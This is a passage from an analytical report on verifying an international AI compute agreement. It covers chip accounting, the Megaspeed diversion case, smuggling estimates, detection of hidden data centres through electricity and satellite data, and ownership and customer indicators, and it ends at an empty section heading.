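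Epoch AI has made much faster progress in finding buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15 per cent was already out of date when they used it. It matches the coverage of Epoch AI's data-centre database at launch, which *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes as 13 large US sites with 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. Coverage was 26 per cent at the end of March 2026 and 44 per cent, across 86 sites, in September. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database gives 46 per cent as of 3 December, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

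Outsiders can use satellite images, permits and company statements to trace nearly half of the world's AI computing power to specific buildings. But these are mostly large American sites, which are the least likely to be secret. The other half probably includes most of the small sites that an inspectorate would find hardest to identify.

### The Megaspeed case

A dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out AI computing from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, shows how this accounting works with real records. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to customs data from those two countries cited in Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg investigation. Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips,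 according to a Bloomberg passage quoted by Epoch AI.

The gap is 50,000 chips, or 37 per cent of the imports. With the 3 per cent error assumed in the example above, it would be about 12 standard errors, too large for ordinary clerical error to explain. Either the visitors did not see all of the chips or some had gone elsewhere.

The breakdown by model is more worrying than the total. More than half of the imported chips were from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, which the United States doesn't allow the company to sell to China. But the visitors from Nvidia saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips, according to Crypto News Navigator, a minor news site that also retells the Bloomberg investigation.

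Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Nvidia said in 2025 that its inspections had found no evidence of diversion and that all the chips were accounted for. Bloomberg found no clear evidence that any chips had gone to China illegally. In December 2025 Nvidia added that it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it found there (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

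Timing may explain some of the gap. Stanciuc reports that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 chips in November 2025. If these are among the 136,000 and arrived after Nvidia's count, they would account for about a third of the gap, leaving about 32,000 chips unexplained.

The November imports raise a different problem, because Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. It says the ban is still in place and that the US Commerce Department has since allowed it to send only parts and replacement components. Bloomberg also found that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips had been sold to Megaspeed through other hardware companies, its count was 50,000 too low. If those are the same 50,000 chips, Nvidia could have compared its own sales figures with what its staff saw and found nothing missing. An inspectorate should therefore take its delivery figures from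 at least two independent sources, such as the seller and the customs service.

Physical checks have not settled the matter either. US inspectors who visited a Malaysian data centre in late 2024 found Nvidia servers still sealed in their crates, according to Tom's Hardware, citing The New York Times. The owner may have been waiting to install them or planning to ship them on. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that American and Singaporean officials made another visit, in Singapore, in June 2025. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware.

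By November 2026 the US Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Malaysia's trade ministry was working with customs to establish whether a local Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026). Megaspeed said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

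Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated under oath on 3 December that Nvidia's site visits had not substantiated the claims of diversion. But he also told senators that Megaspeed had boxes of uninstalled chips, and that Nvidia's staff had the impression "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026) reports that this led Nvidia's general counsel to stop shipments to Megaspeed.

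This case shows how long a very large gap can go unresolved when several parties each check a few sites at different times, though it does not prove that Megaspeed diverted chips. An inspectorate would need the right to count the chips in all of an operator's buildings and warehouses on the same day.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Huang also conceded at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had smuggled 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

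Epoch AI's published figure is a weighted blend of two estimates. The first started with public allegations about chips that had left legitimate supply chains, which came to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then reduced the total for false or exaggerated allegations and increased it for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplied the likely number of vendors inside China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. After an allowance for sales that bypass these vendors, the median was 700,000.

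The estimate of diverted chips depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI's central assumption is that authorities and journalists have discovered about a quarter of the diverted chips, so it counts about four diverted chips for each known one. Its lower bound for the rate is 10 per cent, and it gives the upper bound as 80 per cent in one place and 60 per cent in another. No data on chip smuggling could establish the rate, and Epoch AI drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

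Two cases also account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged total. One is a US indictment over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers. The other is Megaspeed, which contributes 111,000 H100-equivalents, although Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

Other estimates are similar but rely on some of the same work. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, put the figure for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also took much of its vendor model from the think tank, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

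Trade records alone reveal only a small part of this traffic. C4ADS (2026), a US research group that investigates illicit networks, searched them for restricted Nvidia chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It found 50 shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth $13.4 million in total, or about 0.5 per cent of the value alleged in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

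These figures measure breaches of American export controls, not breaches of an AI agreement. Under an agreement, a smuggled chip would be a problem only if nobody declared it. But an owner who fears losing the chip or exposing a supplier has a good reason not to declare it, so states might have to let owners declare smuggled chips without penalty at the start.

### From a gap to a list of sites

A gap between declarations and supply records usually points to an owner or a country, not a specific site. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are somewhere in China, they could fill 66 sites of 10,000 each or more than 40,000 rooms of 16 each. Inspectors would have to find the addresses before they could visit.

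Inspectors could begin with the last confirmed location of each missing chip. In the invented case, suppose the server makers' records show that 2,600 of the 4,000 unaccounted chips went to a declared data centre, 1,100 to a warehouse and 300 to a freight company. Inspectors would then have three addresses to check and a chip count for each. They could also ask landlords, carriers and later buyers what they received. Asking takes little effort, and in the Megaspeed case it was enough to cast doubt on two of the eight operators that Nvidia said it had visited.

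Electricity use could narrow the search for running chips, since 4,000 H100s need about 4 MW. Stored chips draw no power, so warehouses would have to stay on the list however little electricity they use. The inspectorate would also add the operator's other declared sites, because chips delivered to one building may have moved to another without anyone updating the records. If the missing chips are at those sites, the gap is a record-keeping error and inspectors can close the case.

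Sometimes the trail ends at a reseller with no records, or at a border. The inspectorate could then calculate a balance for the whole country: the chips it had at the start, plus imports and domestic production, minus exports, retired chips and the chips its operators have declared. A large remainder would justify asking the government for an explanation, but inspectors would need evidence from outside the supply chain to decide which building to enter.

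## Electricity use and other physical signs

Running chips use electricity and give off heat, whether or not anyone has declared them. Inspectors can compare a declared site's power use with its declared chip count. They can also search electricity records and satellite images for undeclared sites. This evidence is good for large sites but much weaker for small ones.

### From megawatts to chips

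Suppose an operator declares 10,000 H100s at one site. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s has a maximum rating of 10.2 kilowatts (kW). In practice, jobs draw about 80 per cent of that, or 1.02 kW per chip, according to Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a study of how to find hidden AI chips through the US electricity network. If cooling adds 30 per cent, the site should draw about 13.3 MW:

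10,000 × 1.02 kW × 1.3 ≈ 13,300 kW

The rule of thumb of 1 MW per 1,000 H100s is lower because it covers only the servers.

If the meter reads 18 MW, 4.7 MW is unexplained. That is enough to run and cool about 3,600 more H100s, but it could equally be running ordinary servers and data storage. Inspectors can't tell which from the meter alone, but the reading gives them a reason to visit the site and a rough idea of how much equipment to look for.

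The result depends heavily on the figure for cooling.

| Power added for cooling | Expected draw | Unexplained at 18 MW | Extra H100s this could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.2 MW | 5.8 MW | 4,700 |
| 30% | 13.3 MW | 4.7 MW | 3,600 |
| 40% | 14.3 MW | 3.7 MW | 2,600 |
| 60% | 16.3 MW | 1.7 MW | 1,000 |

All of these are realistic. Epoch AI assumes that cooling and other overheads add 20 per cent at peak for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 40 per cent for most others. Parshall uses 60 per cent for small sites and gives a range of 30 to 110 per cent. If overheads were 76 per cent, the declared chips would explain the whole reading. Epoch AI also adds 14 per cent for computing equipment other than the AI servers. Including that equipment, with overheads at 30 per cent, reduces the unexplained power from 4.7 MW to 2.9 MW.

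Inspectors could avoid most of the guesswork about how much electricity the servers use by metering the supply to the server halls separately from the cooling plant. At a site with its own gas turbines, they would also have to add the turbines' output to the grid reading.

The computing power that a given amount of electricity can support also depends on the type of chip. On Parshall's figures, the unexplained 4.7 MW could run about 2,500 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which would match some 5,700 H100s. Existing sites differ widely in how much power they need for the same computing. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* gives 82 MW of computing equipment for 88,000 H100-equivalents at a site in Virginia. Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, needed 158 MW for the same computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

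Sites will differ more in how much computing power they get from each megawatt. Each building in Omaha supplies 79 MW to its computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the first building, which opened in 2024, holds about 40,000 H100-equivalents, and it projects that a fifth building would hold about 400,000 in 2028. An operator can therefore multiply a site's computing power by replacing old chips with new ones, without using more electricity, so inspectors need to know the chip models before they can infer much from a site's electricity use.

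A reading far below the expected figure also needs explaining. The declared chips may be idle, since idle chips draw much less power, or they may be in another building.

### Telling training from other work

Power use can also give a clue to what the chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips compute at once, exchange their results and then compute again. In large runs this cycle repeats about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with it. When chips answer users' requests, power use doesn't follow a regular cycle like this, because the mix of requests keeps changing.

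*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a meter on a site's incoming supply can detect the regular rise and fall in power use during AI training. In the paper's scenario, an operator declares that its chips serve customers, and the inspectorate uses its own meter to check whether a large training run has replaced that work.

Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real site with many chips, so they simulated all their data. Their model of training comes from an earlier study of grid stability. In the model, chips compute for 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, and power drops by about 30 per cent while they exchange results. The researchers built the model of customer work themselves and have not checked it against real measurements. They also added eight small training and fine-tuning jobs behind the same meter, which together account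 for a tenth of the peak power.

The beat is hard to follow because it speeds up and slows down. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so a single overheating chip can delay the whole run. A test for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues propose follows it in four steps:

1. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces, each 16 seconds long.
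2. In each piece, it measures the strength of every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the middle value for that piece.
3. It finds the path through the pieces that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around much.
4. It raises an alarm if the score of this path is above a threshold.

The score is an average over the pieces:

Score = (sum of strengths along the path − sum of jumps) ÷ number of pieces

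Strength is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a frequency's power to the median. A jump is the change in frequency from one piece to the next, measured in steps of one-sixteenth of a cycle per second. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 per cent of simulated recordings without the large training run would exceed it.

With 200 simulated recordings of each kind, the detector found every training run when the beat drifted moderately and 96 per cent when it drifted most. The better of two fixed-frequency tests found 98 per cent with no drift but only 23 per cent with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Utility meters usually record use every 15 minutes or every hour, so the inspectorate would have to install its own meters.

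If each five-minute period is tested separately, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results from many periods into one decision about the site. In 2,000 simulated days of innocent activity, this method raised three false alarms in total. Operators can disguise power patterns, but even the most effective disguise in the simulations failed within a day in 87 per cent of runs. In a small test, it also almost doubled the computing needed to train a model.

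Signals from real sites may be harder to interpret. Some permitted work, such as processing large batches of requests on a schedule, also produces a regular pattern, and so do the power controls on some chips. An innocent site with this kind of equipment would keep setting off the alarm, however long the inspectorate watched. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known patterns for each site.

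Small training runs may also fall outside the range that the detector searches. The three real jobs in Parshall's study ran on 8 or 16 chips and went through a cycle every 10 to 16 seconds, much more slowly than the simulated jobs. A large H100 job that Parshall cites was closer to what Kimpson and colleagues assume.

For an agreement that limits the size of training runs, a more basic problem is that the beat doesn't show how big a run is. A beat would therefore mean little at a site with permission for small runs, but it would be a strong reason for suspicion at a site that has declared only customer work.

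### Searching the grid for undeclared sites

Parshall asks whether US electricity data could reveal a hidden site of 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft would leave unmonitored. Its servers would draw about 16 kW, or about 26 kW with 60 per cent added for cooling. Running around the clock, the site would use as much electricity as 20 average American homes. That much use would stand out on a household's meter, so the search can concentrate on businesses.

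Average power use alone doesn't narrow the search much, because about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. The pattern of use helps more, because AI chips run day and night and most businesses use much less power at night. Engineers measure this with the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, and a site with steady use has one close to 1. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, about 7,000 would have a load factor like an AI site's.

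Koopmanschap and Barten are much more pessimistic. They argue that even a 100 kW site would blend in with millions of American businesses with steady loads. Parshall's figures suggest that far fewer businesses fit that description, since fewer than a million buildings average 25 kW or more and very few of the buildings measured had a flat load. This comparison applies only to a site with its own meter.

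When chips share a meter with other equipment, normal changes in the building's electricity use make them harder to notice. Parshall tested a very simple screen for this case, which flags any meter whose monthly electricity use rises by at least 20 per cent and stays up for six months. Parshall added the constant load of a 16-chip site to real records from each of 804 meters, mostly on university campuses. The screen missed 17 to 26 per cent of these simulated sites in buildings that used one to five times as much power as the chips. For larger buildings, Parshall assumes the chips would go unnoticed and relies on random inspections instead.

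With no chips added, the screen still flagged 17 of the 804 meters, or 2.1 per cent. About 1.22 million US electricity accounts draw at least as much power on average as a 16-chip site. If the screen flagged the same share of those accounts, it would raise about 26,000 false alarms.

This extrapolation is rough. Chance variation in a sample of 804 meters alone allows anything from 16,000 to 41,000. The records also cover only two years and six industrial meters, and a university's electricity use may be steadier or more erratic than a factory's.

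Suppose an operator hides 130 sites of 16 chips each, about the number Parshall estimates it would need to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in two years. If all the sites were in buildings that suit the screen, the screen would flag about 100 of them. Roughly one flagged meter in 250 would lead to hidden chips, compared with one in 9,400 if inspectors chose at random from all 1.22 million accounts. Each inspection would be about 37 times as likely to find chips, but inspectors would still have to rule out 26,000 innocent customers.

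Parshall tried a stricter version that also required the load factor to rise. It flagged only 4 of the 17 innocent meters but missed 46 to 69 per cent of the simulated sites that the simple screen had caught. Both versions depend on a rise in electricity use, so they would miss a site that was already running when the records began.

Faster instruments can help if they are close to the chips. Parshall added the power use of a 16-chip training job to real recordings from the California Institute of Technology and tried to detect when the job started. At one building's main supply, the detector found at least 98 per cent of the starts, with at most two or three false alarms a week. At the campus's main supply, which carries about 20 times as much power, the detector did no better than chance.

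Even a low rate of false alarms becomes unmanageable across a whole country. The United States has about 200,000 feeder lines, which carry power from local substations to customers. One false alarm a day on each line would add up to 6 million a month.

Utilities have nevertheless found hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that this was enough for about 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kW each. The utility, BC Hydro, analysed customers' meters and later also compared the power entering each feeder line with the amount its customers had paid for. It cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. The comparison worked because the growers were not paying for their power, so it would not reveal a hidden AI site that paid its bill.

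Electricity theft is also much more common than hidden AI sites are likely to be. Parshall calculates that the Spanish utility Endesa found fraud in about 17 per cent of its roughly 428,000 inspections in 2024. An AI inspectorate with equally good methods could still have a far lower success rate.

### What satellites can see

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove from the building. Epoch AI looks for this equipment in satellite images, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Many kinds of buildings have generators and substations, so the cooling equipment is usually the most useful sign of the three.

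A 10 MW site that needs only 2,000 square metres of floor normally has tall cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which are economic only above about 5 to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 43 per cent of US commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual.

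At 1 MW, the site can be cooled by the same air-cooled machines as a hospital or hotel. At 0.1 MW, it needs only ordinary air-conditioning units, similar to those in 43 per cent of US commercial buildings.

The main test of satellite detection is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The usual limit of 10 MW rests on this one analysis. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit may be lower, and governments with their own spy satellites may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many ordinary buildings the classifier mistook for data centres, so nobody can estimate from their figures how many false alarms a national search would raise.

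Some large sites are hard to recognise. Epoch AI says Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips could escape detection if its operator tried to hide it.

Several innocent kinds of site can resemble AI data centres. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to distinguish, because they are also buildings full of chips that run day and night. US officials have identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW and up to 500 MW at a single site. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw large amounts of power around the clock, and large hospitals use power steadily and have similar cooling machines. Comparing electricity records with images would rule out many of these sites. A smelter, for example,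 may use as much electricity as a data centre, but its buildings usually look quite different. A crypto mine can match a data centre in both electricity use and appearance, so inspectors may have to go inside to see which chips it uses.

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its size from the cooling equipment:

Power for computing = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ allowance for other heat

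Epoch AI says that 80 per cent of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. If it estimates 100 MW, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. This is accurate enough for a capacity indicator, but not to reveal the 3,600 extra H100s in the example above.

Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It realised that this was implausible for a building of that size and corrected the figure.

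Cooling capacity can also be much greater than the load. At one building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. But its estimate for the computing equipment in each building there is only 79 MW. The permit confirmed the size of the cooling plant, which is a poor guide to the number of chips if the plant has a lot of spare capacity.

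Images can show that a site is about to start operating or has already started. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes an AI site where 17 cooling units were already on the roof of a building whose shell was still under construction. At the Virginia site, the fans on one building's cooling towers had left coloured traces of motion in the image, so Epoch AI concluded that the building was running.

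Thermal images can show activity more directly. The thermal-imaging company SatVu says its satellite images can capture activity by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to DataCentreNews UK. That is fine enough to distinguish neighbouring buildings. Such images could help inspectors notice that a supposedly empty building is hot, though a crypto mine would be hot too. An inspectorate would need published error rates before giving this sign much weight, and SatVu's claims do not include them.

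### Who has to cooperate

| Sign | What it can reveal | Whose cooperation inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Most sites above about 10 MW | Nobody's in the country concerned |
| Images from drones and aircraft | The same outside signs in more detail | The state, which controls its airspace |
| Utility records | Flat or rising loads, down to about 26 kW, with many false alarms | The utilities, and the state if the law protects the records |
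| A fast meter at a declared site | Whether the power use has a training-like beat | The operator, and the state if it must authorise the meter |
| Ground sensors for vibration and noise | Activity at a place already under suspicion | Whoever controls access to the area |

Ground sensors have to be close to a building, so inspectors could use them to confirm a suspicion about a site but not to search a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten think the sensors would be most useful for underground sites, which satellites cannot see.

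Access to utility records depends on national law. Parshall notes that US law gives businesses less protection from searches than households, and that officials can sometimes obtain an administrative warrant for an inspection. Other countries' laws may be stricter, and their governments may not want foreign inspectors to have detailed records of every large electricity user, including weapons factories and military bases. Under an agreement, national authorities could run the screen and give inspectors only the flagged addresses, but inspectors would have to trust the authorities not to remove any.

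Parshall's results depend on the assumption that the meter data have not been falsified. This is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company that is breaking the rules, but much less so when the government itself may be running the hidden site and also controls the utility. Inspectors could check a large site's records against satellite images, but a site of a few hundred chips is too small to recognise from above.

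## Owners, operators and customers as indicators

Chip counts and electricity readings describe a site's equipment, so inspectors would need company registers, leases and billing records to learn about the companies that own, operate or use it. US export officials already use such records to pick out suspicious chip buyers. Most of their warning signs also apply to honest companies, which would be a problem for an AI inspectorate that copied them.

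### Who is responsible for a site

Up to five parties can have a part in one site.

| Role | What the party controls | How it could add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Land, power supply, cooling and entry | Keeping inspectors out |
| Chip owner | The accelerators | Moving or selling chips without telling anyone |
| Operator | The daily running of the machines, and their logs | Filing a false declaration |
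| Tenant | A rented hall or block of servers | Installing servers that the building owner never sees |
| End user | The job that the chips run | Training a forbidden model |

One company can own a data centre, operate it and use its computing power, as Google does when it trains its own models in its own buildings. Often several companies divide these roles. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, noted in guidance that different parties may own the data centre, guard it, own the chips and use the computing power. The guidance was for a 2025 rule that the bureau has since withdrawn.

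The company that owns a data centre may not be the one running the chips or the one using them. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. An inspector who looked up only the building's owner would have had no reason to ask about Alibaba.

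The United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November, along with an Alibaba subsidiary that has business ties to Megaspeed (AsiaOne, *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US*, 2026). Malaysia then advised data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven companies on the list (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). Megaspeed says it is investigating whether it complied with export controls (AFP, *Megaspeed*, 2026).

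Which party matters most depends on the agreement. If the agreement limits training, it is the end user, who may be in another country and never enter the building. Whoever can physically move the chips matters most if the agreement requires all chips to be kept in declared places.

### Location and control

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. The projects were worth $360 billion in total, and the data run to the third quarter of 2024.

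| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company (including in China) | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Almost none | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

US companies ran few of the projects, but those projects made up nearly half of the total value and about three-quarters of the value for which the researchers could name an operator. An inspectorate that worked only with the host government would often be dealing with the wrong party, because the company that holds the logs also answers to the US government.

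The figures are rough because the study uses investment as a proxy for computing power and public information on Chinese projects is thin. The researchers also began by searching for "sovereign compute projects", which probably favoured projects that governments publicise. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services, so their list includes both Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power, and Amazon's cloud business, which owns servers. The study therefore can't show who owned or used the chips.

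### The US list of warning signs

The most relevant official list is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which tells exporters how to spot buyers who may pass chips on illegally. It has 11 red flags and seven recommended checks. The flags include an unknown delivery address, a company with almost no online presence, and an end user whose address is that of a law firm or a virtual office. The checks cover a customer's date of incorporation, owners and line of business.

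The guidance was still current in February 2026, when Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) advised data centres on how to follow it. The guidance is advisory, but an exporter who ignores a red flag risks a penalty, because US law treats awareness of a "high probability" of a violation as knowledge.

Some of the flags on the list would not work in an AI agreement. Three of the 11 depend on a customer's links to China or other listed countries, and a treaty that included China could hardly adopt them. Two more are nearly useless in a growing market because together they cover almost every serious AI company in the world. One marks customers who bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the US controls began, and the other marks customers who did buy them but have bought far more since.

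### Hidden owners, new companies and state control

An owner who plans to break an agreement has a reason to keep their name out of ownership records. A change of ownership can also make chips harder to trace, because the seller no longer has them and the buyer may deny receiving them. But investment funds often trade data centres, and property groups routinely set up a separate company for each building.

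A missing name in public sources is weak evidence of a violation. Richardson and colleagues found no operator for 53 per cent of projects, partly because many were still at the planning stage. Even if the same share held for all sites and every violator were among those with no named operator, a site without a name would be less than twice as likely to be in violation as the average site. Leaving the owner's name blank on a compulsory declaration would be much rarer and would deserve far more weight.

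Company registers show directors and shareholders, though a listed shareholder may be a shell company. Accounts and loan documents can reveal more. Megaspeed's financial statements for 2024 list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, and Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, traced financing between Alibaba and Megaspeed. A lender or a dominant customer can have great influence without owning shares. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, describes a CBS News report about Nvidia customers that appeared to be American-owned but were controlled by Chinese entities.

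A new company with very large orders may exist only to receive chips for somebody else. Megaspeed, which imported billions of dollars' worth of chips within three years of its founding, fits this pattern. Its Singapore office showed no signs of activity when The Straits Times visited in October 2025. However, the AI boom has produced many real companies that grew just as suddenly, and an established group may create a new subsidiary for one campus. Inspectors can easily find incorporation dates in company registers, but they would learn more by comparing those dates with suppliers' order books and asking where the money came from.

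Military or state control could matter because a government can hide a site more easily than a company can. It may control the utility, the customs service and the site's guards, and it can cite national security to keep inspectors out. But full or partial state ownership is too common to narrow the search much. Public, private and mixed projects appeared in similar numbers in Richardson and colleagues' data, so this indicator would flag around two-thirds of them. It would also flag nearly all the supercomputers, many of which forecast the weather or serve universities. Military use is a narrower indicator, but the procurement contracts that would reveal it are often secret. A government could also run a forbidden project through a private company.

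### One large customer or thousands of small ones

A big training run needs many chips working on one job, so it matters how a site divides its chips among customers. If a site with 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed gives 5,000 customers two chips each, each customer would need about 32 years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, while a customer with 8,000 of the chips would need three days.

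The largest customer's share of a site is a good indicator of capacity but a poor indicator of suspicious activity, because leading AI developers often rent whole buildings, and a company that trains models on its own chips is its own dominant customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that such companies should not escape oversight by calling their work internal. A declaration would therefore have to count in-house teams as customers.

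Billing records would show the shares. Heim and colleagues say that cloud companies already have these records, along with basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They think this is probably enough to estimate how much computing a job has used and to judge whether it is training a model. Checking what data a model trained on, or whether the developer ran a required safety test, would need access to the customer's code and data.

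Inspectors would also have to combine records across sites. A customer with 300 chips at each of ten sites has 3,000 in total but looks small at each one.

### Customers without names and uses that don't fit

An operator that doesn't know who is using its chips can't vouch for how they are used. Innocent operators can be in this position because they sell through resellers or let small customers sign up with little more than a payment card. An unidentified customer with two chips is hardly worth a visit, but one with 2,000 is a serious gap in the operator's records. Identity checks and payment records would show whether the unidentified customers are small or large.

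The United States has no general rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed one for foreign customers in January 2024. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA policy database based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as not finalised, and no final version appears to have followed.

Narrower rules are in force. Under licensing guidelines from January 2026, Chinese companies that want certain US chips must screen their own customers, according to Morgan Lewis. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has gone further since 19 November, requiring overseas data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from China and other listed countries. Before that, renting out computing power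 did not count as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. Exporters therefore had much less reason to ask who was using the chips remotely.

The new rule requires a licence when a data centre supplies companies based in those countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in about a month. Data centres that work together as one count as a single site, so the rule still covers some customers who spread their work across several. The rule was weeks old in early December, and existing services have 90 days to obtain a licence, so nobody yet knows how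 well operators can trace their customers' owners.

A stated use that doesn't fit the hardware is another possible sign. The Bureau's guidance recommends checking whether a customer's business is consistent with its order. A small web-hosting company that buys 4,000 accelerators and fast network links to connect them should be able to explain why. It may have a good reason, such as a plan to rent out AI computing or to serve a large model to the public, which can require much the same equipment as training one. Purchase orders and network plans would show the mismatch but not the reason for it.

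The physical version of this test is more useful. One red flag is a data centre that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space for the chips on order. If 5,000 H100s go to a building with a 1 MW supply, about 4,000 of them can't be running there. The operator may be waiting for a bigger grid connection, which inspectors can check with the utility.

### How far to trust these signs

There has been no violation of an AI agreement to test these indicators against. Export-control cases are the nearest substitute, but they are biased. The Bureau based its red flags on diversion schemes it had already found, and it gives no figures for how many honest customers also show these red flags. If investigators look mainly at new companies with obscure owners, most of the offenders they catch will be of that kind. Megaspeed isn't an independent test either. US officials began investigating it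 in 2024, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), so the case may have helped shape the 2025 list.

A fair test of these indicators would take sites that inspectors had chosen at random and compare those that have the indicators with those that don't. If one site in a thousand were in violation, 200 random visits a year would find about one violation every five years, too few to learn from. Errors in declarations would be more common, so an inspectorate could check fairly soon whether sites with hidden owners or unnamed customers declared the wrong number of chips more often, although carelessness and cheating may have different causes.

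Until then, these signs should carry little weight in choosing sites, apart from the largest customer's share, which is based on arithmetic. They would be more useful for deciding what to ask on a visit and which of an operator's other buildings to include.

### What a customer list gives away

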